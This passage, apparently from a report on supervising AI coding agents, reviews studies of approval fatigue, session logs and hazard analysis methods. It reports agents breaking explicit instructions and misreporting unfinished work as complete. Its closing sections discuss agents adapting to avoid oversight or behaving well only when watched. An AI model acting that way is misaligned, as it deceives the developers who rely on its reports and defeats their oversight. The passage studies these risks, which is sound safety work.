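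The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem. Fatigue could explain the decline, but testers who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default.

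Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

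Knowing about the danger did not seem to make people review agents' actions more carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, and the sample is not representative. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed the survey implausibly fast.

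Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary.

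Part of the increase in interruptions may come from users turning off approval for each command. Users who approve each command can stop the agent by refusing one, but those who have turned approval off have to interrupt it. Interruptions would then rise even if users were no more watchful. Their reasons for interrupting also varied. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

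### What the logs leave out

Logs have made observation very cheap. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, whereas the team that built the infusion model spent months on a single ward. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers of public software who had agreed to log them. But most of their figures have more than one explanation:

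| What the logs show | What could explain it |
|---|---|
| Users pushed back after 45.7% of turns | The agent was wrong, or the user's request was unclear |
| Users neither interrupted nor pushed back in about half of turns | The work was good, they did not check it, or they corrected it by hand |
| 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the saved project | The rest was bad, or it was a useful experiment |
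| The share rose to 65% when the agent wrote almost all the saved code | The agent's work suited the task better, or users looked at it less closely |

Baumann and colleagues mention both explanations for the last result. They also found that sessions in which agents wrote almost all the code introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. This makes it hard to treat a high acceptance rate as evidence of quality.

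Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents, but counted a breakdown only when the developer objected. This is a particular problem for finding hazards, because the data leave out episodes where a developer deleted the agent's work without objecting or never noticed what was wrong with it. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 38% involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction and 23% involved an agent misreporting its own work, for example by describing unfinished work as complete.

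Tang and colleagues report that 90.5% of the episodes wasted people's effort or reduced their trust without doing irreversible damage to a system. This figure offers limited reassurance because a language model rated the severity, and it matched the experts' ratings in only 64% of the cases they checked. The worst damage may also come from mistakes that nobody objected to.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched their agents work. Many did much of their supervising beforehand, by setting limits, agreeing a plan and splitting the task into small pieces that were easy to check. Afterwards they often relied on shortcuts, assuming that the agent had followed the plan if the plan was good, and that the code was correct if the tests passed. One developer reported reading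 and approving every line, while others only skimmed.

In a log of interruptions, a developer who spent an hour on the plan can look the same as an inattentive one. The interviews also help explain why Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of the permission requests. Many people seem to save their attention for the plan. That is a reasonable way to prevent misunderstandings, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous command that wasn't in the plan.

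The interviews also have limits. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Anthropic's turns had grown from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn to more than 45 minutes. A quick look at the result is probably a less reliable check on 45 minutes of work than on one minute.

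None of these studies measured how long people spend reviewing what agents do. Anthropic timed the agent, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their timings don't include the user's time. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from Copilot, a simpler tool that completes code. In their own survey, 83% of respondents said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely mentally demanding. More frequent approval requests are therefore unlikely to help. *Hedwig* (2026) found that 11 of 21 experienced users surveyed preferred agents to check in at important milestones.

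### When the automated part varies

FRAM analysts usually assume that people's work varies and machines' work hardly does. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop this assumption because an AI agent's work can vary as much as a person's. The agent also works much faster than a person and isn't restrained by social pressures. It is easy to add the agent to a FRAM diagram as one more function with a variable output, but harder to find out how that output varies.

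Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest questions for analysts to ask during design, including how constant a system's output is when the input stays the same and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. They apply these questions to an imaginary tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If small changes in the data keep altering the order, a busy controller may not be able to make sense of it in time. The controller may then ignore the tool or follow its recommendations without understanding them.

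A model-first analysis can include these questions, but only trials can answer them. A few trials can easily miss rare behaviour, as with the simulator studies of pilots.

STPA handles variation fairly well, since a command is unsafe in a given context however rarely the controller gives it. Explaining why the controller gave the command is harder. An analyst could trace the lane-keeping assistant's push towards the cyclist to a rule about the indicator, which an engineer could rewrite, but a language model has no such rule. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that AI can violate several conditions under which older hazard analysis worked well, including mostly deterministic behaviour and explicitly programmed goals. They offer prompts to help STPA analysts find causes specific to AI, but these do not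 yet fully address systems with several agents, systems that modify themselves, or controllers that are part human and part AI, such as a developer working with an agent.

### Updates and strategic behaviour

Observations of coding agents can be out of date in months, while observations of drivers passing cyclists might still be useful in ten years. When a company replaces the model, the agent's behaviour may change overnight, but its supervisors' habits still suit the old model. The product around the model changes too. Anthropic began making its automated check the default for many users in August 2026, so the 97% approval rate reflects a way of working that many of them may no longer use.

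Results from the same dataset can differ considerably within a year. Tang and colleagues cite an early release of SWE-chat in which 44% of agent-written code survived into the saved project, compared with 59.4% in the later release. The difference could come from better agents, different users or changes in the analysis. Over the eight months the dataset covers, the share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the saved code rose from under 20% to more than half. Tang and colleagues also found that breakdowns became less common overall, but that broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of them. Safeguards designed for the earlier mix of breakdowns would have targeted the wrong problems.

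Some model-first results stay valid longer than observation-first results. A stop command can come too late whichever AI model the company uses, so that entry stays in the table, but the limit in minutes becomes outdated because a faster agent leaves less time to stop it. After each update, a company would need to repeat at least the observations behind its time limits and alert settings, which is practical now that most of the data comes from logs.

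FRAM analysts assume that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent adapting its behaviour to avoid oversight would violate this assumption, though none of their four patterns depends on such an agent. STPA does not assume good intentions, since a command that exceeds the agent's task is unsafe whether the agent issues it by mistake or deliberately. But the engineer's process model may depend on the agent's own explanation of its work, so an STPA team that wants to account for strategic behaviour has to find feedback from another source.

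Observation-first analysis is less reliable when an agent behaves strategically, because a long record without incidents may not predict what the agent will do later. By the rule of three, 20,000 sessions without a serious incident would put the rate below about one in 6,700 sessions, if the sessions are independent and the agent behaves the same way in future. But an agent that could tell when people were watching might behave well in all 20,000 sessions and differently when unobserved, and analysts would not detect this by collecting more sessions of the same kind.
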